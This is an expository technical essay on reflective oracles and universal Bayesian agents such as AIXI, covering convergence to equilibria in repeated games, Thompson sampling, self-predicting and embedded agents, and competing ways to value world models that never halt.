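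Leike and colleagues point out that the class loses this property if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action. After a round in which both players defected, every strategy in the enlarged class defects, including tit for tat. But a player who thinks the opponent is probably using tit for tat may do better by cooperating once, because the opponent will then return to cooperation.

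### A class that contains its own best replies

The completed oracle machines solve the problem. Leike and colleagues proved (Corollary 24) that for every prior whose weights a program can approach from below, a machine with the oracle can play the optimal strategy. These machines can also play every computable strategy.

For one player, the game and the other players together form an environment. If machines with oracle O run the game and the other players, a single machine with O can run the whole environment. The environment is therefore one of the player's hypotheses, even if the other players are Bayesians with the same class of hypotheses.

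When players already know the game and each other's programs, the same tools extend the one-shot result on Nash equilibria to games of any length. Each player's program constructs the best reply to the others' programs, and Kleene's theorem lets the programs refer to one another. The players also respond optimally after histories that never occur, so the equilibrium is subgame perfect. Every computable game has a subgame perfect equilibrium of this kind that is limit computable.

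Earlier results had suggested that a large class with a grain of truth was impossible. John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that in games like Matching Pennies, no class can meet four conditions at once:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
- The class stays the same under simple changes, such as renaming the actions.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.
- For every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random strategy gives more than some fixed probability.

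Wyeth and colleagues show that the reflective class violates the last condition. Given a list of all the machines, a strategy can query the oracle in round t about whether machine t would choose action 1, then do the opposite. If machine t is a deterministic strategy, this strategy's action in round t always differs from machine t's. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each one takes at least one action to which this strategy gives zero probability.

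Dean Foster and Peyton Young gave a different argument in 2001. Players who choose best replies will only randomise when two actions are exactly equally good. If we add a small random real number to each payoff, ties have probability zero. Players in Matching Pennies then don't randomise, so they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict.

Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting does not allow arbitrary real payoffs, because the class is countable. Their result therefore does not cover Foster and Young's games. They add that the oracle can create exact ties. The players' beliefs include machines that sometimes fail to halt, and the oracle determines how to complete them. It can thereby shift the beliefs enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

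### Players who know the game

In 2016, Leike and colleagues wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now applied immediately. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the 2016 paper, found that the paper had neither proved this nor constructed the class of strategies the theorem needs. The paper had also required each player to know that the others were Bayesians, which is unnecessary.

Their own proof uses a dominant strategy, which they build like the dominant predictor but with actions as outputs. Each player uses this strategy to predict every other player and plays a best reply. Theorem 21 states that in any computable game repeated forever, for every ε above zero, there is with probability 1 a finite time after which the probabilities of the players' future play are within ε of those of an ε-Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy.

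A player doesn't start out with an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a Bayesian who has seen the opponent mostly choose rock may well choose paper. The theorem implies that such advantages eventually disappear if all the players learn this way.

The Bayesian players in the theorem can learn to randomise, even though a Bayesian always has a deterministic best reply. This is because they choose by calling the oracle, which may randomise when the actions are tied. In Matching Pennies, if they care little about later rounds, they end up choosing heads about half the time.

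### Players who don't know the game

The theorem fails if the players also have to learn the game. Suppose that in our two-button example, pressing blue in the bad case makes both buttons give a reward of 0 forever. Blue is now worth 1 in the good case and 0 in the bad case, or 0.5 on average. Red is still worth 0.6, so AIXI presses red forever. It never learns which case it is in, because red gives the same reward in both.

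Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much damage a prior can do in this way. A simplicity prior depends on the choice of universal machine, which determines which programs count as short. An unlucky choice can produce what they call a dogmatic prior, under which AIXI may believe that any departure from some fixed strategy will almost certainly lead to "hell", where all later rewards are 0.

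Leike and colleagues used dogmatic priors to construct a case of Matching Pennies in which the players fail to reach an equilibrium. The first player, who wins if the pennies match, repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always chooses heads. The first player therefore wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round against the other's current strategy, the first by always choosing heads and the second by repeating tails, tails, heads.

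With a discount factor of 0.9, the first player's future is always worth at least 0.63 and the second player's at least 0.29. If each believes that any other action leads to hell with probability 0.9, changing strategy is worth at most 0.1. Both players therefore keep their strategies and never find out that hell doesn't exist.

Both players have a grain of truth, and both learn to predict the rewards of the strategy they follow, but they don't learn what rewards other strategies would bring. This particular failure couldn't happen if the players knew they were playing Matching Pennies, because the second player would know that flipping a fair coin wins half the rounds against any opponent.

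### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, a method that dates from 1933, makes an agent explore by acting on one hypothesis at a time. The agent repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random according to the current weights.
2. Follow the optimal strategy for that environment for a number of rounds.
3. Update the weights on what happened and draw again.

The number of rounds in step 2 is the effective horizon, after which the remaining rewards have at most a fraction ε of the current total weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, this horizon is 7 rounds for ε = 0.5 and 44 for ε = 0.01. The agent lowers ε towards zero over time, so it follows each hypothesis for longer.

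In the version of the button example with a permanent penalty, the agent draws the good case half the time and then presses blue. If it draws the bad case, it presses red for a while, learns nothing, and draws again. The chance that it still hasn't pressed blue after ten draws is about one in a thousand.

An agent is *asymptotically optimal in mean* if the expected gap between the value of its strategy and the best possible value, from the current history onwards, goes to zero. Thompson sampling has this property for every environment in the reflective class. The standard is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't count losses the agent can no longer recover. If the agent presses the blue button and it turns out to be bad, the agent loses all its future rewards, but the gap is zero because no strategy could now do better than 0. This holds even though pressing red forever was the better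 plan by the agent's own prior.

Leike and colleagues proved a convergence result for players who use asymptotically optimal strategies (Theorem 28). Let σ be a game, possibly one long game without repetition, that a machine with reflective oracle O can run. Let π₁, …, πₙ be strategies that machines with O can play and that are asymptotically optimal in mean for the class of environments of O. Then for every ε > 0 and every player i, the probability that πᵢ is an ε-best response at time t converges to 1 as t grows. An ε-best response falls short of the best possible value by less than ε.

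The proof is short because each player's environment, which includes the other players, is in the class. The expected gap therefore goes to zero. Since the gap is never negative, it can't often be large when its average is small. If the expected gap is 0.001, for example, the probability of a gap of at least 0.05 is at most 0.001/0.05, or 2%.

The players don't need to know how many others there are, or that there are any. But they learn only about histories that occur, so they generally don't reach a subgame perfect equilibrium, unlike players who know each other's programs. With a limit computable oracle, one set of limit computable strategies achieves this convergence in every computable game.

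Wyeth and colleagues found that Thompson sampling needs a stricter condition on the prior than the Bayesian mixture does. The prior's weights must add up to 1, and a machine with the oracle must be able to compute them to any precision. If the weights add up to 0.7, a draw fails with probability 0.3, and after a failed draw the agent never acts again. Completion repairs the mixture's predictions, but Thompson sampling needs the separate weight of each environment. One could use the oracle to complete each weight, but it is unclear whether the completed weights would add up to 1.

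### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI considers every sequence of actions it might take later. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its later actions instead. It values an action by the rewards it expects if it takes that action now and then behaves as it predicts. The idea is that each choice improves on the predicted behaviour, and the agent then learns to predict its improved behaviour.

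For this to work, the agent's strategy must belong to the class that the agent uses to predict itself. Catt and colleagues assumed this but did not give such a class. Wyeth and colleagues proved that the reflective class has the required property. In their Theorem 31, the environments use the same oracle as the strategies, so the agent can consider environments that contain other agents like itself.

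Belonging to the class doesn't guarantee that the agent behaves well. Suppose that a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 every round. Another action, A, gives nothing at first but lets the agent choose B in the next round, which gives 1 every round from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, A followed by B is worth 0.9. If the agent thinks it would choose B with probability only 0.1, and would otherwise get nothing, A seems to be worth 0.09, so it keeps taking the safe action. If it took A, it would see that B was better and choose it, but it never takes A and so never learns this about itself.

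*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves a general result of this kind for agents that plan any fixed number of rounds ahead. For some computable environment and some universal machine, such an agent doesn't converge to a best response to its own beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth. This result disproves Catt and colleagues' conjecture that all reasonable classes satisfy a condition that excludes this failure.

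### A universe that contains the agent

Self-AIXI models itself and its environment separately. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the two models in a single hypothesis, a "universe", which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent updates its beliefs about universes on its actions as well as its percepts, so its own actions can be evidence about other agents, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself.

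A simplicity prior makes this evidence matter. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe and its environment, which contains a copy of the agent, takes 1,050, describing both together might take only 1,060 bits, because one description of the program serves for both. The prior therefore gives this universe far more weight than it would if the agent and the environment were independent. Theorem 5.36 states that under a simplicity prior the two are dependent in some universes, whichever universal machine, encoding or oracle one uses, and there is no upper limit on how strong the dependence can be.

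The paper uses a reflective oracle to construct universes and their mixture in the same way as the hypotheses and the dominant predictor for bit sequences. This class of universes contains all computable universes, and also universes where these agents interact in an environment that a machine with the oracle can run. The agents can plan over an infinite future.

By Corollary 5.30, a group of such agents converges to a *subjective* equilibrium. For every ε above zero, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, each agent plays a best response to its own beliefs and predicts what will actually happen to within ε. This condition is weaker than a Nash equilibrium because an agent can be wrong about what would follow from actions it doesn't take. The dogmatic players of Matching Pennies eventually satisfy a similar condition.

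### The reflective universal inductor

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* objects that a reflective oracle can give a machine's non-halting probability to any output, whether or not a simple program would produce it. The paper instead proposes a reflective universal inductor, which is a mixture of machines that leaves out the non-halting probability. The machines share an oracle that answers only questions about the mixture, of the form "is the probability that the next bit is b, given the history h, greater than p?". The oracle may randomise its answer only if the probability is exactly p.

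The three programs from the previous section show the difference. After 111, one program prints 1 forever, one loops and one flips coins.

| Treatment of the looping program | Probability of 1 | Probability of 0 | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective oracle that fills in 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Reflective oracle that fills in 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reflective universal inductor | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

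The paper concedes that the arbitrary outputs do little harm to prediction if the true universe never gets stuck. The mixture still converges to accurate predictions, and the bound on its total loss still holds.

To prove that the inductor exists, the paper restricts the machines. Before each output bit, a machine must fix a number N without calling the oracle, and it can then make at most N calls. It may still run forever. The restriction excludes the machine that repeats a question until the answer is 0. With this limit, a small change in the oracle can't make a machine's actual probabilities jump, so the oracle can answer questions about those probabilities without needing filled-in values.

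Because exact planning can require infinitely many calls, the restriction also limits the agents to planning a finite number of rounds ahead and comparing values approximately. They still converge to an approximate subjective equilibrium if they plan further ahead and more precisely as time passes. All the agents must also share the same prior, because the oracle describes a mixture with one particular prior. The paper leaves open whether a given prior has only one such inductor.

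| Agents | What they must know | Prior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesians in a repeated game | Their own payoffs and everyone's past actions | Weights that a program can approach from below | Play close to an ε-Nash equilibrium |
| Thompson samplers | Only their own history | Weights that add up to 1 and that a machine with the oracle can compute to any precision | ε-best responses with probability approaching 1 |
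| Embedded agents with a reflective oracle | Only their own history | Weights that a program can approach from below, possibly different for each agent | Subjective equilibrium |
| Embedded agents with a reflective universal inductor | Only their own history | One shared prior | Approximate subjective equilibrium |

### One oracle for everyone

All four results assume that every agent uses the same oracle. A player's hypotheses are machines with the player's own oracle, so they may not include an opponent that uses a different one. As we saw, one can build any distribution over infinite strings into some reflective oracle. An opponent with a different oracle could therefore choose its moves from a distribution that no machine with the player's oracle can generate.

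Giving each player a separate oracle would not be simple, because each oracle would have to answer questions about machines that use the others. Wyeth and colleagues face a version of this problem when players have different sets of actions. They solve it with a single oracle that distinguishes types of output. If a machine is supposed to choose one of the first player's actions but never halts, the oracle divides the missing probability among those actions only.

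They find it plausible that people treat others as having roughly as much computing power as themselves, and that limited computing power forces people to stop reasoning about each other eventually. But they find it hard to justify assuming that everyone stops at the same fixed point. They think this assumption is more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself, and suggest more speculatively that members of a common culture, or parts of one mind, might share something like an oracle. The environment needn't use an oracle, as long as it belongs to the class.

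## What an agent should make of a world model that never halts

For one-shot games, Fallenstein and colleagues assumed that the agent's world program halts whichever action the agent takes. Without this assumption, we need to assign a value to a run that never produces an outcome, and that value can determine which action the agent takes.

Suppose action 0 always gives utility 0.6. Action 1 gives 0.8 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the world program loops forever. The comparison machine E runs the world once with each action and compares the utilities, so it halts only if the run with action 1 halts. If it halts, it outputs 1 with probability (0.8 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.6. Overall, E outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and never halts with probability 0.5.

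The filled-in value q can therefore be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. The agent's action is the answer to O(E, 1/2), and neither of the oracle's two rules applies at that threshold. The agent takes action 1 if q is above 0.5 and action 0 if q is below 0.5, and a reflective oracle can produce either result.

### The utility of a loop

Let v be the utility we give to a loop. Action 1 is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × v, or 0.4 + v/2. This is more than 0.6 exactly when v is greater than 0.4.

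If the loop were an ordinary outcome with utility v, E would output 1 with probability (v − 0.6 + 1)/2 in those runs. Its total probability of outputting 1 would be 0.3 + 0.5 × (v + 0.4)/2, or 0.4 + v/4. Setting this equal to q gives the utility that each value of q implies, v = 4q − 1.6.

| Filled-in value q | Implied utility v of the loop | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
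| 0.5 | 0.4 | Either |
| 0.65 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 |

Utilities are supposed to lie between 0 and 1, but the oracle can treat the loop as worse than the worst outcome or better than the best, because it fills in the output of E rather than the outcome of the world. If it fills in 0 for every looping run, it treats action 1 as worse than action 0 by 1, even though action 0 is worth only 0.6.

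As a result, the agent can make a choice that no permitted value of v would justify. Suppose the loop has probability 0.2 instead of 0.5. Action 1 is then worth at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if the loop is worth nothing. But E outputs 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0 with probability 0.32, so neither rule applies and the oracle may still choose action 0.

The action labels matter too. In the original example, an oracle that fills in 0 for every loop makes the agent take the safe action, because that action is labeled 0. If we swap the labels, the same rule makes the agent take the risky action, and the implied utility of the loop changes from −0.4 to 1.6.

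We can avoid both problems by completing each action's outcome separately. Let U be a machine that runs the world with action 1 and then outputs 1 with probability equal to the utility. In the original example, U outputs 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.1, so its filled-in value lies between 0.4 and 0.9, and v lies between 0 and 1. A new comparison machine can use binary search to draw one bit from the completion of U and one from that of the matching machine for action 0. This machine always halts, so the oracle must answer correctly about it. If the loop has probability 0.2, the filled-in value of U is at least 0.64, and the agent must take action 1.

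The learning agents in the previous section already work roughly this way, because the oracle completes their percepts, which include the rewards. But in the original example v can still be above or below 0.4. The next table compares this method with three other ways to treat the lost probability.

| Treatment of the loop | Utility v of the loop | Expected utility of action 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
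| Death with utility 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Action 0 |
| Renormalising, which counts only runs that halt | 0.8 | 0.8 | Action 1 |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 0 | 0.4 | Action 0 |
| Filled in by the oracle for each action | 0 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.9 | Either |

### Lost probability as death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the lost probability in AIXI's world model as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. AIXI chooses each action based on a history that ends in a percept, so if the next percept never arrives, it can't act again. The paper argues that it is natural to call this death.

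Their Theorem 5 compares an environment that loses probability with one that has an explicit death state. In the second environment, a special percept occurs with exactly the probability that the first one loses, then repeats forever with reward 0. Every strategy has the same value in both environments, because neither a reward of 0 nor a reward that never arrives adds anything to the total. So AIXI behaves as if death had reward 0, even though nobody specified this.

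Giving the loop a utility of 0 is a problem because the zero point of a utility scale is normally arbitrary. If every program halts, subtracting 1 from all utilities doesn't change which action is best, but in our example it does. Action 0 is now worth −0.4. Action 1 gives −0.2 half of the time and still gives 0 when it loops, so it is worth −0.1 and the agent takes it. Subtracting any number c has the same effect as setting v = c on the original scale, so the agent's choice changes at c = 0.4.

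Martin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action certain to kill it at once, as long as some other action has positive value (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available (Theorem 8). They tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, but acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

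*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to utility functions that also give a value to histories that end, so the utility of death, v, doesn't have to be 0. If a designer set v to 0.5, for example, the agent would take action 1.

They also question whether lost probability should be interpreted as a chance of death, since they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. Their doubt seems right. A program might reproduce the first ten percepts and then loop forever because it is searching for a number that doesn't exist, which is no reason to think the agent is in danger.

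### Renormalising

If a loop is only a defect in a hypothesis, we can discard the lost probability. Solomonoff's normalisation does this for percepts as it does for bits. In our example, the outcome with utility 0.8 has probability 1/2 out of a total of 1/2, so normalising raises its probability to 1 and the agent takes action 1.

The result would be the same if action 1 looped 99% of the time. If loops represented death, the agent would ignore a very large risk. Martin and colleagues describe the renormalised version of an environment as "safe" because the chance of death in it is always zero.

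Renormalising can also make an agent evaluate its actions with different sets of hypotheses. Suppose our example arises from two hypotheses with equal weight.

| Hypothesis | Utility of action 0 | Utility of action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.8 |
| Pessimistic | 0.2 | Loops |
| Average after renormalising | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The agent takes action 1, even though action 0 is better under the optimistic hypothesis, the only one that gives action 1 an outcome. Action 1 looks good only because the pessimistic hypothesis gives it no outcome and so counts only against action 0.

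### Lost probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter propose treating lost probability as complete ignorance about what happens next. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the lost probability among the possible continuations. In our example, the expected utility of action 1 could be anything from 0.4 to 0.9.

This range includes 0.6, so the agent needs another rule to choose an action. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which extends the ordinary average to probabilities that don't add up to 1. For the sets they consider, it equals the lowest expected utility in the set. Action 1 therefore has a value of 0.4, and the agent takes action 0.

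This agrees with the death treatment when the worst possible future has utility 0, but it doesn't depend on where we set zero. If we subtract 1 from all utilities, the worst possible future has utility −1. Action 1 is then worth −0.1 − 0.5 = −0.6 and action 0 is worth −0.4, so the agent still takes action 0.

Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows how the two treatments can differ. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. An agent that always takes action 1 gets a total of 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward in round t with probability 1/2^t, so its expected total is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + ...) = 2/3. If the end of the interaction is treated as death, with reward 0 from then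 on, always taking action 1 is better.

But 0 isn't a possible reward in this environment. In the worst case, every missing reward is 1, which adds another 2/3 and brings the expected total for action 2 to 4/3. Under the ignorance treatment, always taking action 2 is therefore better than always taking action 1.

Wyeth and Hutter also give a mathematical reason for using the worst case. If a program can approach the probabilities and the utility function from below, and the utility function is continuous and never negative, it can also approach the worst-case value from below. Its estimate starts with the worst outcome for every unfinished run and rises whenever the program finds a better result. With negative rewards and death at 0, each new reward lowers the estimate, so this method generally fails. They caution that this advantage doesn't directly improve the known approximations of AIXI.

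They acknowledge that treating the loop as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. An optimistic agent could use the top of the range, 0.9, and take action 1. They suggest one might instead look for a philosophically justified way to normalise.

### Are the filled-in values arbitrary?

The main reason to let the oracle fill in the lost probability is that an agent can then compare its actions and still be one of the machines in its own hypothesis class.

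The obvious objection is that the values are arbitrary, as the method's developers acknowledge. Benya_Fallenstein wrote that the oracle will "fill in the probabilities arbitrarily", and Leike and colleagues also describe the assignment as arbitrary. In our example, two agents with the same program, beliefs and utility function can therefore make different choices if they have different oracles.

The choice can also depend on how a programmer writes a hypothesis, because machines with the same output probabilities can have different completions, as Wyeth and colleagues noted. Suppose we write the world program of our example in two ways, with the same outcomes and the same probability of looping. The oracle could fill in v = 0.2 for one version and v = 0.7 for the other, so the agent would take action 0 in the first case and action 1 in the second.

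Leike and colleagues say that the completions are at least consistent, meaning that a machine that runs another machine has the same completion. The oracle's rules do not guarantee this for a direct simulation. If L loops forever and L′ simulates L, both have a = 0 and b = 0, so the oracle can use 0.3 for L and 0.7 for L′. The rules do guarantee consistency if L′ instead queries the oracle about L and draws its output from L's completion, because L′ then always halts and its value must be 0.3.

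Could we remove the arbitrariness by requiring the oracle to follow a fixed rule? Suppose the rule determines q from a and b alone, so that machines with the same output probabilities always have the same completion. No reflective oracle can follow such a rule, as two machines show:

- The first machine keeps asking about itself with threshold 3/4 until the answer is 0, and then outputs 1. As in the earlier version with threshold 1/2, the oracle always has to answer 1. The machine therefore loops forever, and its q is at least 3/4.
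- The second machine keeps asking about itself with threshold 1/4 until the answer is 1, and then outputs 0. Any chance of the answer 1 would make it certain to output 0, so the oracle always has to answer 0. This machine also loops forever, but its q is at most 1/4.

Both machines have a = 0 and b = 0, yet every reflective oracle must complete them differently. An oracle therefore can't always count looping as death with utility 0, or always assign it the worst outcome, because either rule would give the first machine q = 0. Always renormalising fails too. If we change the first machine so that it starts by outputting 0 with probability 0.1, its q must still be at least 3/4, but renormalising would give 0.

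Some arbitrariness is therefore unavoidable, but that doesn't make a particular filled-in value a good basis for a decision. The other replies are arguments that these values rarely matter.

### Hypotheses that always halt

Completion doesn't change the probabilities of a machine that is certain to halt with a valid output. Lemma 10 of Wyeth and colleagues shows that for every probability distribution over sequences that an ordinary program can compute, a single machine has that distribution as its completion under every reflective oracle. The machine may loop after a string that has probability zero, but what the oracle fills in there doesn't affect the distribution.

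So every computable hypothesis has at least one version that doesn't depend on the oracle. The other hypotheses remain in the agent's prior, and the agent has no general way to identify them. An oracle gives the same answers about a machine with q = 0.6 whether the machine always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.6, or loops half the time and the oracle assigns the missing probability.

If we complete each action's outcome separately, a loop with probability m can change an action's expected utility by at most m. If action 1 loops with probability 0.2, its expected utility is between 0.64 and 0.84, so the agent prefers it to action 0 under every oracle. If it loops with probability 0.5, the range is 0.4 to 0.9, and the choice depends on the oracle.

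### What learning can correct

A learning agent treats the filled-in values as predictions. *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* calls the distribution the oracle uses after a loop "arbitrary but fixed". Because the distribution is fixed, the agent can test it against what happens, and the hypothesis loses weight if its predictions are bad. The limit on total log loss that Kusum uses holds for every reflective oracle, so it also limits the total loss from bad filled-in values.

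An agent gets this evidence only if it takes the relevant action. Suppose it plays our example repeatedly and gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under both, action 0 gives a reward of 0.6 in every round until the agent first takes action 1. Under the true hypothesis, action 1 always gives 0.8. Under the other, the program loops in every round from the first time the agent takes action 1, and the oracle fills in rewards that average v whatever the agent does next.

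- With an oracle for which v = 0.5, switching to action 1 is worth 0.65. The agent tries it and gets 0.8. The looping hypothesis loses weight unless the oracle also happens to predict 0.8, in which case it does no harm.
- With an oracle for which v = 0.2, switching is worth only 0.5. The agent takes action 0 forever. Both hypotheses predict the resulting rewards perfectly, so their weights never change.

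The agent receives 0.8 per round with one oracle and 0.6 with the other, and more experience never removes the difference. Leike and Hutter produced similar behaviour with dogmatic priors, which come from an unlucky choice of universal machine, but here an unlucky oracle is enough to cause it. A Thompson sampler would not stay stuck, because it eventually draws the true hypothesis and tries action 1, but it would also try action 1 if that action were a trap.

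The death treatment has this problem too. Martin and colleagues describe an environment where one action is always safe and the other is like jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never finds evidence about whether jumping would kill it.

Where AIXI does take risks, experience can mislead it. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 in every round, and the agent also considers a version without this danger. The safe version assigns each percept a slightly higher probability, so after the agent survives 22 rounds, the true environment's weight relative to the safe one has fallen to about a tenth of its original value. The only observation that could favour the dangerous environment is the agent's own death, which the agent can't learn from. By Theorem 11, AIXI's estimate of its chance of death on the path it follows goes to zero, even if the true chance doesn't.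 So if lost probability does represent death, an agent can't learn this from experience.

### Choosing before learning

Agents that make a single oracle call always halt, so a world program can run any number of them without getting stuck. But other parts of the world program can still fail to halt. In our example, taking action 1 might start a search for a pair of twin primes above some very large number. The agent halts and outputs its action, but the world program may then run forever. The 2014 oracle's halting test could have identified such a program, but later reflective oracles don't provide this test.

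These replies give little help to an agent that chooses only once. Its world program may loop, the loop may have nothing to do with other agents, and the agent has no later rounds to correct a bad filled-in value. In our example, whether it takes action 1 depends on whether v is above 0.4, and if the agent relies on the oracle, the oracle determines that.

The designer can make this decision instead of the oracle by putting a time limit in the world program. If a run hasn't finished after N steps, the program stops and returns an outcome with a utility v chosen by the designer. The comparison machine then always halts, so the oracle has no freedom. The limit may also cut off runs that would have finished later. If 10% of the successful runs of action 1 take longer than N steps, action 1 is worth 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × v, and v has to be above about 0.44 instead of 0.4.

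A longer limit makes this error smaller, but no program can find a long enough limit for every world. Suppose a program could always find a limit that cut off less than half of the probability of halting runs. We could give it a world that runs some ordinary program. If the ordinary program ever halts, it must halt within the limit, so we could decide whether it halts by running it for that long.
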